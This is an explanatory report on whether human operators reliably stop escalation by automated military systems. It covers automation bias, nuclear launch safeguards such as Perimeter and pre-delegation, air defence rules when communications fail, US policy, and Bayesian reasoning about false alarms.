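# Whether human override reliably stops escalation by automated military systems

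## What a human override is, and when it is tested

A human override occurs when a person refuses or reverses what an automated system recommends or is about to do. Many armed forces keep a person between the machine's output and the use of force, and expect that person to stop a mistaken attack. Some automated military systems watch for nuclear missiles, or search surveillance data and propose targets. Air defence systems identify and track aircraft and missiles, and can fire on them to protect a ship, a base or a city. At least 89 armed forces operate air defence systems, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of how much control their operators really have. The hardest case for an override is when an operator has lost contact with superiors and believes that an attack is under way.

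In an invented example, two neighbouring states have spent a week threatening each other, and a crew of three is on night duty at an air defence battery near a city. Their screen marks a radar track as an incoming cruise missile, ninety seconds away. The commander tries to ask regional headquarters whether anyone else can see it, but the radio and the telephone line are both dead. The track is an airliner that took off late, but nobody at the battery knows this.

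How the army has set up the battery determines what the crew must do to save the airliner. With a human in the loop, the battery cannot launch until a person approves, so the airliner survives if the crew does nothing. With a human on the loop, the battery launches unless a person stops it in time, so everyone on board dies if the crew does nothing. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, set out both categories and a third, "out of the loop", for weapons that select targets and fire without human input. It used the word "override" only for a human on the loop. Here, the word also covers a crew in the loop that withholds its approval, but it covers only decisions that prevent the use of force, not a commander's decision to overrule the machine in order to shoot.

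Crews may behave differently depending on what happens if they do nothing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a consistent finding in psychology that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equal. If operators judge their own choices the same way, that would favour doing nothing, which means holding fire when they are in the loop and letting the system launch when they are on the loop. This is an inference from general research on blame, not a result about air defence crews.

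The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets itself, but the operator can end the engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026 during a 90-day review of the directive, matches semi-autonomous weapons roughly to a human in the loop and operator-supervised ones to a human on the loop. The match is only rough because policy matters as much as engineering. For example, the article says the Altius drone can fly a whole mission by itself, but its operator must still make the final decision to strike, according to the manufacturer's chief executive.

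Some weapons can be switched between the two arrangements. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two of them, the US Army's Patriot air defence system and its US Navy counterpart, Aegis. Each has an "in the loop" mode, in which a user must fire, and an "on the loop" mode, in which the system fires and the user can only halt it. For these weapons, the terms therefore describe how a crew is operating the system at a given time.

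Shooting down the neighbour's airliner in such a week would be an escalation, a step that widens or intensifies a conflict. The term covers everything from firing on one aircraft to launching nuclear weapons. The commander with the dead radio is an isolated operator, a person in charge of a weapon or warning system who cannot reach superiors or other sources of information. This commander cannot ask the officer who could have said yes or no, and the crew cannot check a second radar picture, the airport's departure list or with the civil controller who knew about the late take-off. They have only their own judgement to recognise that the warning is a false alarm, meaning that no attack is taking place.

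### Judging, authorising and firing

Somebody has to judge whether the warning is true, somebody has to authorise force, and somebody has to carry out the order. A human "in the loop" may hold all of these roles or only one.

Official language sometimes separates the decision to use a weapon from the act of carrying it out. The Department of Defense directive addresses separately the people who authorise, direct and operate a weapon. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes US nuclear policy, which refers to "informing and executing decisions by the President". Under that wording, some officers inform the decision and others execute it, but only the President makes it.

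Two people who both count as in the loop can therefore have very different power to stop a mistake. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false in 1983, had no missiles of his own to launch or hold back. A missile silo crew can refuse to turn its keys, but it has no radar picture to check the order against. In the invented battery, headquarters normally authorises each launch, but if the radio fails, the crew is still able to fire without that authorisation.

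Automation can also identify targets and leave the firing to people. On Patriot and Aegis, identifying a track and engaging it are separate functions. Under manual identification, a user decides whether the track is friendly, unknown or hostile from its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to a coded radio query that friendly aircraft can answer. Under automatic identification, the system assigns the label. A crew may then fire every shot themselves, which formally keeps a human in the loop, yet contribute very little to the judgement of what they are firing at.

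The same split appears with decision-support systems, software that analyses data and recommends a judgement or action to a person who decides. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US commanders in the war against Iran used one of these, the Maven Smart System, to get targeting information in minutes instead of hours or days. The commander still authorises the strike, but that does not show how much judging the commander does in those minutes.

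### Obeying a wrong machine, rejecting a right one

Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. An operator with this bias reads the screen and stops checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that describes automated cues becoming a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

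The resulting errors take two forms. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as firing at the airliner because the screen showed "missile". An error of omission is missing something that the system did not flag. For example, if the battery's software normally alerts the crew when a track follows a civil air route, but the alert fails, a crew that never thinks to look at the chart makes an omission error.

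Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing. It means rejecting automated advice that is correct, or more accurate than one's own judgement. If the track in the example really were a missile, a commander who remembered two false tracks from last month might decide that this was another and let it hit the city. Aversion can also lead to shooting, as when the screen correctly labels the track as an airliner and a frightened crew fires anyway.

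A crew that learned only to distrust its equipment would never act on a false alarm, but it would also dismiss warnings of a real attack. The directive rules this out by defining minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and by expressly excluding the lower risk that would come from never engaging targets.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that measured both the benefit and the harm of software alerts for people prescribing drugs. Correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition with no software. Participants who ignored the software altogether would have avoided the harm but lost the benefit. These percentages apply to prescribing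 and don't measure how often an air defence crew would err.

There is less evidence from armed forces. Kahn and colleagues describe behavioural research on automation bias in military settings as limited, and argue that aversion to automation can do as much harm, even though bias gets more attention. They also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with support that was constantly accurate than with support whose accuracy varied. Operators of a very good warning system may therefore be worse at catching its rare mistakes.

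Automation bias does not explain every wrong approval. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" can misdescribe errors that have several different causes, and that training, a favoured remedy, does not address all of them. This caution applies especially to an isolated crew. If the crew's system is right nearly every time and they have no other source of information, they might trust it exactly as much as its accuracy warrants and still shoot down an airliner.

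### Four questions for each case

Few real incidents or experiments reproduce the situation in the invented battery. How close each one comes depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Did an automated system indicate an attack?
2. Had the operator lost contact with superiors and other sources of information?
3. Did the operator believe that the attack was real?
4. Could the operator alone fire, or stop the firing?

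If no machine indicated an attack, the operator had nothing to override, and any mistake was the operator's own. If the radio worked, a superior may have stopped the escalation instead of the operator. If other people also had to agree before a weapon could fire, the result is as much evidence about them as about the operator. Petrov had an automated warning but also a working telephone. The Iranian crew that shot down Flight PS752, a Ukrainian airliner, in 2020 had lost contact with its command and was able to fire.

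The operator's belief about the warning needs the most care. An operator who works out that a warning is false and holds fire has overridden the machine, but no longer believes there is a target. An operator who thinks the missile is real needs some other reason to hold fire, such as a rule against firing without an order, a wish for confirmation from a second source, or an unwillingness to kill on evidence that could be wrong. Evidence that people can recognize false alarms therefore does not establish that they hold fire when they believe an alarm. Belief also comes in degrees, and operators may report a firmer belief afterwards than they held at the time.

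### Two opposing expectations

Some people argue that humans bring context and restraint that machines lack. The battery commander might doubt that an enemy would start a war with a single missile, or notice that the track is climbing like an airliner. Human Rights Watch argues that telling a frightened civilian from a dangerous combatant requires understanding human intentions, and that people who empathise with others are more reluctant to harm them. It accepts that soldiers also act out of fear and anger, but denies that emotion always leads to irrational killing.

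US policy relies on people in a similar way. The 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would write those levels of judgement into law and add "ultimate human responsibility". Neither phrase specifies how much checking an operator must do. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says no single level of judgement suits every case.

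The opposing view is that a person who relies on the same false information as the machine will approve its error. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined in detail the failures of four that had brought down civilian or friendly military aircraft. They concluded that automation had moved operators from active control to passive supervision, in roles that were "minimal but impossibly complex". They argue that control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system picks targets and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and can scrutinise the machine's decision. Training could give the crew in the example a good knowledge of its equipment, but the crew would still depend on the incorrect display to understand the situation. Because Bode and Watts chose cases that ended in disaster, their work is better evidence of how human control fails than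 of how often it does.

People who disagree about autonomous weapons can share the worry that human oversight may be too limited to be effective. Human Rights Watch treats a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is very limited. In support, it cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favours lethal autonomous robots but wrote that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

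Much of the disagreement depends on what information the operator has. Both views allow that the airliner has a good chance if the commander has a working telephone. Without one, most of the context is gone and the airliner's safety depends on the commander's restraint. Restraint is also harder to predict than the hopeful view suggests, because it depends on what the weapon would do. A crew that believes a missile is about to hit a city can fire out of compassion, since it expects firing to save the people below and kill nobody. But a humane nuclear commander who believes enemy missiles are already in flight still has a reason to hold fire, because retaliation would kill a great many people and might save none.

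## What weapons systems allow an operator to do when communications are lost

An army decides in advance what a crew may do if it loses contact with headquarters. Under hold by default, the crew may not fire without an order, whatever its screen shows. Under fire by default, loss of contact combined with other signs of attack permits the crew to fire or triggers firing automatically. An obedient battery commander with ninety seconds to decide whether to fire on a misidentified airliner would spare it under hold by default but might destroy it under fire by default.

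Either default can be set by a rule or built into the equipment. A rule against firing works only if the crew obeys it, whereas a physical lock prevents a launch until someone elsewhere supplies a code or key. Iran had a rule against firing without contact when one of its crews shot down Flight PS752, but the crew was still physically able to launch. A lock would have stopped them, but it would also have stopped a crew with a dead radio from firing at a real incoming cruise missile, which is why air defence forces rarely accept such locks.

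Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a history of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, describes the "always/never" dilemma, in which leaders want the weapons always to work when they order their use and never to work otherwise. Every safeguard that makes an unauthorised launch harder also gives an enemy something to attack, since killing the people who hold the codes could stop everyone who needs them from launching.

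Locks also make it harder to learn from past cases how crews decide, because when a crew without the code does not fire, no one can tell whether it would have fired if it could.

### Locks, keys and votes

Nuclear forces have the strictest forms of hold by default. In 1960 members of the US Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent an unauthorised take-off. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe in National Security Action Memorandum 160, since declassified. The lock, called a permissive action link, is a switch inside the weapon that keeps the arming circuit open until someone enters the right code. Without the code, the warhead cannot produce a nuclear explosion even if someone drops it. Later versions disable the weapon after a few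 wrong entries.

A code lock can prevent a crew from launching without authorization only if the crew does not know the code. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a leading scholar of nuclear command, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the missiles' unlock code to eight zeros and that every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. If Blair was right, crews in those years were restrained by rules rather than by the lock.

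The two-person rule prevents anyone who has the code from launching alone. Two officers staff each underground Minuteman launch centre, and either can refuse to launch. They must turn their keys together, at stations too far apart for one person to reach both.

A Minuteman squadron has five launch centres that share fifty missiles, and each centre can send commands to all fifty. When both officers in a centre turn their keys, they cast one vote to launch. A second centre's vote launches the missiles. Any crew that considers a vote improper can cancel it by transmitting an inhibit command. By Blair's account, a single vote also starts a timer, and the missiles launch when it runs out unless a crew has cancelled the vote. The timer allows one surviving crew to carry out an order after an attack has destroyed the other four.

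The squadron therefore combines both defaults. It does not launch without a code from higher command, but once a crew has the code and has voted to launch, silence from the neighbouring centres counts as consent.

These safeguards do not protect against a mistaken presidential order. If a President ordered a launch because of a false warning, all five crews would receive the same authentic message with genuine codes, and the ten officers checking it would find nothing wrong. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once, so they do not count as independent checks.

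For most of the Cold War, American missile submarines had no coded lock. Several officers had to cooperate to launch, but they needed nothing physical from shore. Since 1997, crews have needed a combination, sent in the launch order, to open a safe containing a launch key. The officers of the Soviet submarine B-59 also needed no code from Moscow to fire the nuclear torpedo they had aboard during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

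### Authority given in advance

Pre-delegation gives a lower commander advance authority to use a weapon in stated circumstances, such as loss of contact. President Eisenhower approved it in 1957, and his administration issued detailed instructions to senior commanders in 1959. If there was no time to get a decision from the President, the instructions allowed named commanders to use nuclear weapons to defend the United States or major American forces abroad, and to retaliate for a nuclear attack. The National Security Archive, a research institute, released the instructions in 2001.

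In a memorandum of January 1961, within days of taking office, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned the President that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative if a communications failure at either end kept him from reaching the White House.

By 1968, instructions code-named "Furtherance" came closer to a standing order. They provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack, even a conventional or accidental one. That October, President Johnson's advisers persuaded him to change the plan so that a conventional attack would no longer lead automatically to a nuclear response. The documents establish what commanders were permitted to do, but not how readily they would have done it, since no commander ever used the authority.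 Whether the United States still pre-delegates any authority to use nuclear weapons is secret.

Each new British prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack destroys the government. Each submarine carries its letter in a safe, and the commander opens it only after concluding that this has happened. The historian Peter Hennessy, who has interviewed many of the people involved, reports that the checks include whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. He and others describe the likely choices as retaliating, not retaliating, placing the submarine under an ally's command, or using the commander's own judgement. The letters are shredded unread when the prime minister leaves office, so outsiders don't know which instructions any submarine has carried.

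The BBC reported in 2007, and the Ministry of Defence confirmed, that a British submarine crew can fire its nuclear missiles without a code from outside the boat. The BBC also found papers from the 1960s in which the Royal Navy resisted coded locks because they would imply that senior officers might disobey orders. More than one person aboard must still take part in a launch. But if the commander wrongly concluded that Britain had been destroyed, and the prime minister's letter called for retaliation, only other officers who doubted that conclusion could stop the launch.

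North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces provides that if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided beforehand. This could equally mean that a machine would launch the missiles or that missile units would carry out orders already issued, and no public evidence shows which is correct.

*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a delayed launch order to make mistakes less likely. It criticises the US option of launching under attack, which dates from 1979. Planners wanted Minuteman missiles launched within 30 minutes of reliable warning. The launch sequence takes at least five minutes, leaving at most 25 to detect and assess the attack, reach the President and decide. Under the paper's alternative, "decide under attack", which it credits to the retired admiral James Winnefeld,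 the President could order a strike to take place later and cancel it if the warning proved false. The order would stand even if the President died or communications failed.

This would relieve the President of having to choose before the evidence is in. It would also mean that a crew that heard nothing more would carry out the strike. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could exploit this by convincingly faking an attack on several warning systems, provoking the delayed order and then cutting communications. They answer that the delay leaves time to find another channel, and that more channels would survive because no missiles had landed. That seems right for an accidental false alarm. It is less reassuring when someone has set out to isolate the crews, since a crew that could not receive the cancellation would not know it had been sent.

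### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built the most elaborate known system for firing after contact is lost. Western writers often call it the "Dead Hand", but the best accounts describe a semi-automatic system, Perimeter, with people at the last step. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the end of the Cold War arms race, describes a test in November 1984 and entry into service in early 1985. The sequence runs roughly as follows:

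1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff activates the system, which is otherwise dormant. This gives the bunker crew provisional permission to launch.
2. A network of sensors looks for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as ground shock, radiation and a jump in air pressure.
3. The system checks whether its communication links with the leadership still work. If they do, the decision stays with the leadership.
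4. If the sensors have detected explosions and the links are dead, launch authority passes to a few duty officers in a deep underground bunker.
5. If those officers decide to act, they launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. In flight the rockets broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

In theory, this is the closest known arrangement to the hardest case for a human override. In that case, a machine reports an attack, and the officers cannot reach anyone above them, have every reason to believe the report, and are able to launch.

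The evidence that Perimeter exists is good. The 1984 test involved real rockets, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in a newspaper interview that the system existed and was on duty. The details rest largely on testimony. Blair brought the system to wide attention in the *New York Times* in 1993, and Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile forces colonel who had worked on it, described it in his book *C3* (2003). Blair worked with Yarynich and Hoffman interviewed him at length, so the three accounts are not fully independent.

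The bunker officers matter most here, but other witnesses are less clear about them. Former Soviet officials interviewed by a Pentagon contractor in the early 1990s disagreed about whether engineers had also completed a fully automatic version, in which no person made the final decision. According to Hoffman, Soviet leaders considered such a machine and rejected it. If he is right, they deliberately left the final decision to people rather than sensors.

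No one knows what those officers would do. Hoffman, Yarynich and Blair report no case in which a crew received launch authority for real, and an exercise cannot make a crew believe that their country is being destroyed. The officers might refuse because retaliation would save nobody, or they might have trained to launch for so long that they would not see it as a decision.

Yarynich argued that Perimeter restrained the leadership, because a leader who trusted it to retaliate later could wait out an ambiguous warning instead of launching at once. Falcone and colleagues make much the same case for their delayed order. Both schemes give the leader more time but shift the risk of a mistake to the people who might have to act without a leader.

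### Air defence when headquarters is silent

An air defence crew has far less time than a missile submarine and usually no lock at all. Its limits come mostly from a weapons control status, a standing order that higher command can raise or lower as the danger changes. American and NATO forces use three:

- **Weapons hold:** fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
- **Weapons tight:** fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.
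- **Weapons free:** fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

The hypothetical airliner is fairly safe under weapons hold. Under weapons tight, its safety depends on whether the "missile" label on the screen counts as positive identification. Under weapons free, it is in great danger once it fails to answer the coded radio query, because airliners do not carry the military equipment needed to answer it.

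Weapons hold is also less restrictive than its name suggests, because American rules of engagement give every unit commander the right and obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. This exception applies whenever the commander believes an attack is under way, including when a false alarm causes that belief. A battery on weapons hold that mistakes an airliner for a missile aimed at it may therefore fire without asking for permission. If the supposed missile seems to be heading for the city instead, the battery may do so only if its orders extend the right of defence to what it is protecting.

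US Army doctrine provides for loss of contact. Under centralised control, a higher headquarters must approve each engagement. Under decentralised control, the battery may engage within its rules while headquarters monitors it and can intervene to stop it. A battery that loses all contact switches to autonomous operation, meaning that the unit, not the machine, acts independently. Its commander identifies and engages targets under the last control status received and the standing rules. This American default gives an isolated commander more authority than one in contact with headquarters, though local orders can be stricter, as Iran's were.

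The engagement mode, in the loop or on the loop, is a separate setting that does not change when communications are lost. A battery that had switched to automatic mode for an expected missile raid would keep engaging tracks that met its criteria after losing contact with headquarters, which could no longer order the crew to return to manual. *Army of None* (2018), a study of autonomous weapons by former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, describes a safeguard on Aegis warships for this sort of problem. The crew can use a key-operated fire inhibit switch to stop all firing, whatever the software is doing. Because the crew controls the switch, it still works when they are isolated, provided that they doubt the system in time to use it.

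Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, writes that air and missile defence was automated because humans cannot react quickly enough to a saturation attack, one with more incoming weapons than a crew can handle. Where direct control is not feasible, she suggested a technical limit set in advance, similar to a circuit breaker, that would halt runaway escalation. Such a limit has an advantage over a supervisor when a crew is isolated, because it needs no radio.

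### Rules on human control

The US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons addresses weapons that lose contact with their operators much more than operators who lose contact with their superiors. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area that commanders intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement unless it obtains further input from an operator. The directive mentions "communications degradation" only in a list of possible causes of failure, and it has no provision on what operators may do when they cannot reach their superiors. Rules of engagement cover that situation, and for an isolated crew they include self-defence.

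The original 2012 directive went further by requiring that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms be unable to choose new targets themselves if communications failed. The 2023 text omits this requirement and relies on the general one about time, area and operator input.

It also exempts from senior review many of the weapons an isolated crew is most likely to operate. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised systems do not if they defend a base or a crewed vessel against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and engage only materiel targets, meaning equipment, not people. That limit would not rule out engaging an airliner that the system had mistaken for a missile, because the system would have classified the airliner as equipment.

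Kania observed in 2018 that the US military had no full definition of "in the loop", and the 2023 glossary still has none. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the new version did not radically change the 2012 policy and was an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

A further revision of the directive is overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. No new text appears to have been published by early December 2026. The memorandum asks for systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and defines controllability as the ability to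 monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not specify who should take that action when the chain of command cannot be reached.

In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported a memorandum of 30 November that set October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The memorandum's mission statement concerns building cheap unmanned systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", and does not cover what operators should do when communications are lost.

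How closely developers follow the existing guidance is also uncertain. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials told the auditors that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But developers would rely on this monitoring to discover that a system was mislabelling airliners, an error that a crew without communications is poorly placed to detect.

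### Pledges on nuclear weapons

Commitments about nuclear weapons are worded more firmly, but they cover less than they seem to. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out the President's nuclear decisions. The provision assumes that the President has made a decision. It implies that a crew that has received no order should hold fire, but it does not address any authority that a President might have delegated in advance.

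NSPM-11 may have removed a related safeguard, which barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to presidential nuclear decisions. The safeguard was in a framework published with the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and "associated guidance", which appears to include the framework, but it also called for a classified annex that could contain a replacement.

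Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. Both pledges rule out a machine that launches by itself, but neither specifies which human must decide or what that person must know. A submarine captain who fired without orders, on a mistaken belief, would break his navy's rules but not the Lima pledge, because a human would still have made the decision. Perimeter's bunker officers would also have complied with the pledge if the Soviet Union had been a party to it.

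The UN General Assembly has dealt mainly with autonomous weapons in general. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for a resolution arranging further talks. A late 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command called for human control, and the United States and Russia voted against it. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and neither of these two contains a rule for an operator who has lost contact.

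Training comes closest to reaching an operator who has lost contact with headquarters, because the operator can still draw on it. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on military AI by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues note that it urges states to train the people who use these systems to understand their limits and to mitigate automation bias. A UN expert group's draft text of May 2025 also called for measures to detect and correct that bias. Experiments would be needed to show whether training works when communications are lost, and the Declaration contains none.

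### AI decision support in the 2026 war with Iran

The war with Iran shows the kind of human control that armed forces now practise on a large scale. The US command for the Middle East reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses computer vision and machine learning to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, relying on press reports, call such systems a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short time.

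Before the war, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With fewer people handling each target, fewer are in a position to notice that one is wrong. The figures measure only output, so they do not show whether that happened in Iran. The published reports do not record how often commanders rejected recommendations, or why.

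Much may also depend on what commanders decide beforehand. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of suspected militants in Gaza, suggested that operators had only seconds to approve each strike. Kahn and colleagues think that account is probably incorrect. They attribute the system's use to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement. An officer who approves a target under such a threshold is applying someone else's earlier judgement, much as a battery crew does under a weapons-free order.

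Maven's users in the Iran war differed in almost every way from an operator who has lost communications. They were choosing targets for an offensive, their networks worked, and their superiors were involved. The published accounts describe no commander who believed an attack was incoming and could not reach anyone. A system that pools data from many sources is also least useful to a crew that has lost its links, which would have only its own radar and whatever the software last received.

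## How losing contact changes the judgement that an attack is real

A crew that loses contact during an alarm can no longer check the alarm with anyone else, and may also take the silence as further evidence of an attack. An enemy about to strike has good reason to cut its target's communications, so an alarm together with a loss of contact suggests an attack more strongly than an alarm alone. How much more strongly depends on why contact was lost, which an isolated crew usually cannot find out.

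Military planners have long expected a nuclear war to begin with a loss of communications. Bracken (2020) reports in *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* that many American war games of the Cold War opened with a Soviet salvo against Washington and high-altitude nuclear explosions over Nebraska, meant to knock out the power and telephone networks. In a crisis, NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, would have treated an unexplained sensor failure as a positive sign of attack, because saboteurs or jamming might have caused it. This account comes from Bruce Blair, whom Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) quote in the *Appendix and Supplement* to a paper on inadvertent nuclear war. Russian procedures were somewhat similar.

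### Adding silence to an alarm

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In words, the chance of an attack given some evidence is the share of all occasions with that evidence on which an attack is really happening. In symbols, with A for an attack and E for the evidence:

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / [P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | not A) × P(not A)]

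P(A) is the prior, the chance of an attack before the evidence arrived. P(E | A) is the chance of seeing the evidence if an attack is under way.

The following calculation uses invented numbers throughout. On any given night, the battery from the earlier example has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming under attack. Its sensor detects 99% of attacks, and on a night without one it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is:

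(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09, or 9%

The sensor is very good, yet about ten of every eleven alarms are false, because quiet nights so greatly outnumber attacks.

The crew then loses radio contact. It estimates that this would happen in 50% of attacks but only 1% of the time otherwise, so losing contact is 50 times more likely in an attack. Putting both pieces of evidence into the formula raises the estimated chance of an attack to about 83%.

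That figure depends on the crew assuming, perhaps without noticing, that a false alarm and a dead radio would have unrelated causes. A power surge could both put a false track on the screen and burn out the radio. If whatever causes a false alarm also cuts contact 30% of the time, the correct figure is about 14%. The table shows the same calculations as counts over 10 million nights, with an attack on 1,000 of them.

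| What has happened | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Alarm and lost contact, unrelated causes | 495 | about 100 | 83% |
| Alarm and lost contact, often with one cause | 495 | about 3,000 | 14% |

Even a weak link between the two failures greatly lowers the chance that an attack is real. If the fault behind a false alarm cuts contact 5% of the time instead of 1%, that chance falls from 83% to about 50%. A crew might also be unsure whether any link exists. If it were 90% confident that the causes were unrelated, and gave the remaining 10% to the case where the fault cuts contact 30% of the time, the chance of an attack would be about 56%.

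Real crews would have to guess at all of these inputs. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that probabilities for warning systems may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence for estimating them, and the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) makes the same point about a detector's false-alarm rate. Engineers have far fewer chances to measure how often a radio fails during a false alarm than how often it fails on ordinary days.

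Military commanders have lost contact before for reasons other than a nuclear attack. In 1961 American commanders lost contact with their warning radars although no attack was taking place. Bracken describes a breakdown in military communications on 11 September 2001, although the hijackers did not set out to cause one. NORAD had to ask three times for someone from the civil aviation authority to join an emergency conference call. The official who joined, 14 minutes after the first request, knew nothing about the emergency procedures. Vladimir Putin sought reassurance about the raised American alert level, but the White House could not reach the President to answer him. A real attack was under way that day, but a nuclear crew that took the silence for the start of a nuclear war would have been wrong.

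The estimated chance of attack before the alarm matters as much as the loss of contact. If a week of threats raised that chance tenfold for the battery, to 1 in 1,000, the alarm alone would put the chance of a real attack at 50%. Some increase is reasonable in a crisis, but NORAD's method, as Blair described it, gave political tension a great deal of weight. It counted satellites, radars and strategic intelligence equally, and positive signs from any two justified high confidence. In a tense week, strategic intelligence might already have been positive, so one false alarm from one sensor could have been enough to justify high confidence.

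People also find this sort of reasoning hard. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people use unreliable alarms, describes an experiment in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians what a positive test result implied about a patient. The physicians worked out the right answer in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts like those in the table. They got most of the problems wrong in both formats, even though they worked under better conditions than a crew with ninety seconds would have.

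### How likely an attack must be before firing makes sense

A crew that puts the chance of an attack at 83% still has to decide whether that is high enough to fire. The answer depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let C_false be the cost of firing when there is no attack, and C_miss the cost of failing to fire at a real attacker. If p is the chance of an attack, firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The two are equal at the threshold

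p* = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

and above it, firing is the less costly choice on average.

Suppose one crew considers letting a missile through four times as bad as destroying an airliner. It fires if the chance of an attack is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Another crew weighs the two the other way round and fires only above 80%. At 83% both crews fire, and at 14% neither does, so in this example the decision depends more on what the crew assumes about its radio than on how it values lives. The crews act differently only when the chance is between 20% and 80%. If the cause of a false alarm also cut contact 10% of the time, for instance, the chance of an attack would be about 33%, and only the first crew would fire.

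Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, worked out a version of this threshold for nuclear war. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called it the "critical risk", the probability of being struck at which a state would be indifferent between striking first and waiting. It depends on the value of three outcomes, namely no war, striking first and being struck first:

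critical risk = (no war − striking first) / (no war − being struck first)

This is the same formula as p*. C_false is what a state loses by starting a war that was not coming, and C_miss is the extra harm it suffers by letting the enemy strike first. With invented values of 0 for no war, −80 for striking first and −100 for being struck first, the critical risk is 0.8. If the state's forces and cities become so exposed that being struck first is worth −400, the critical risk drops to 0.2, even though the value of peace has not changed.

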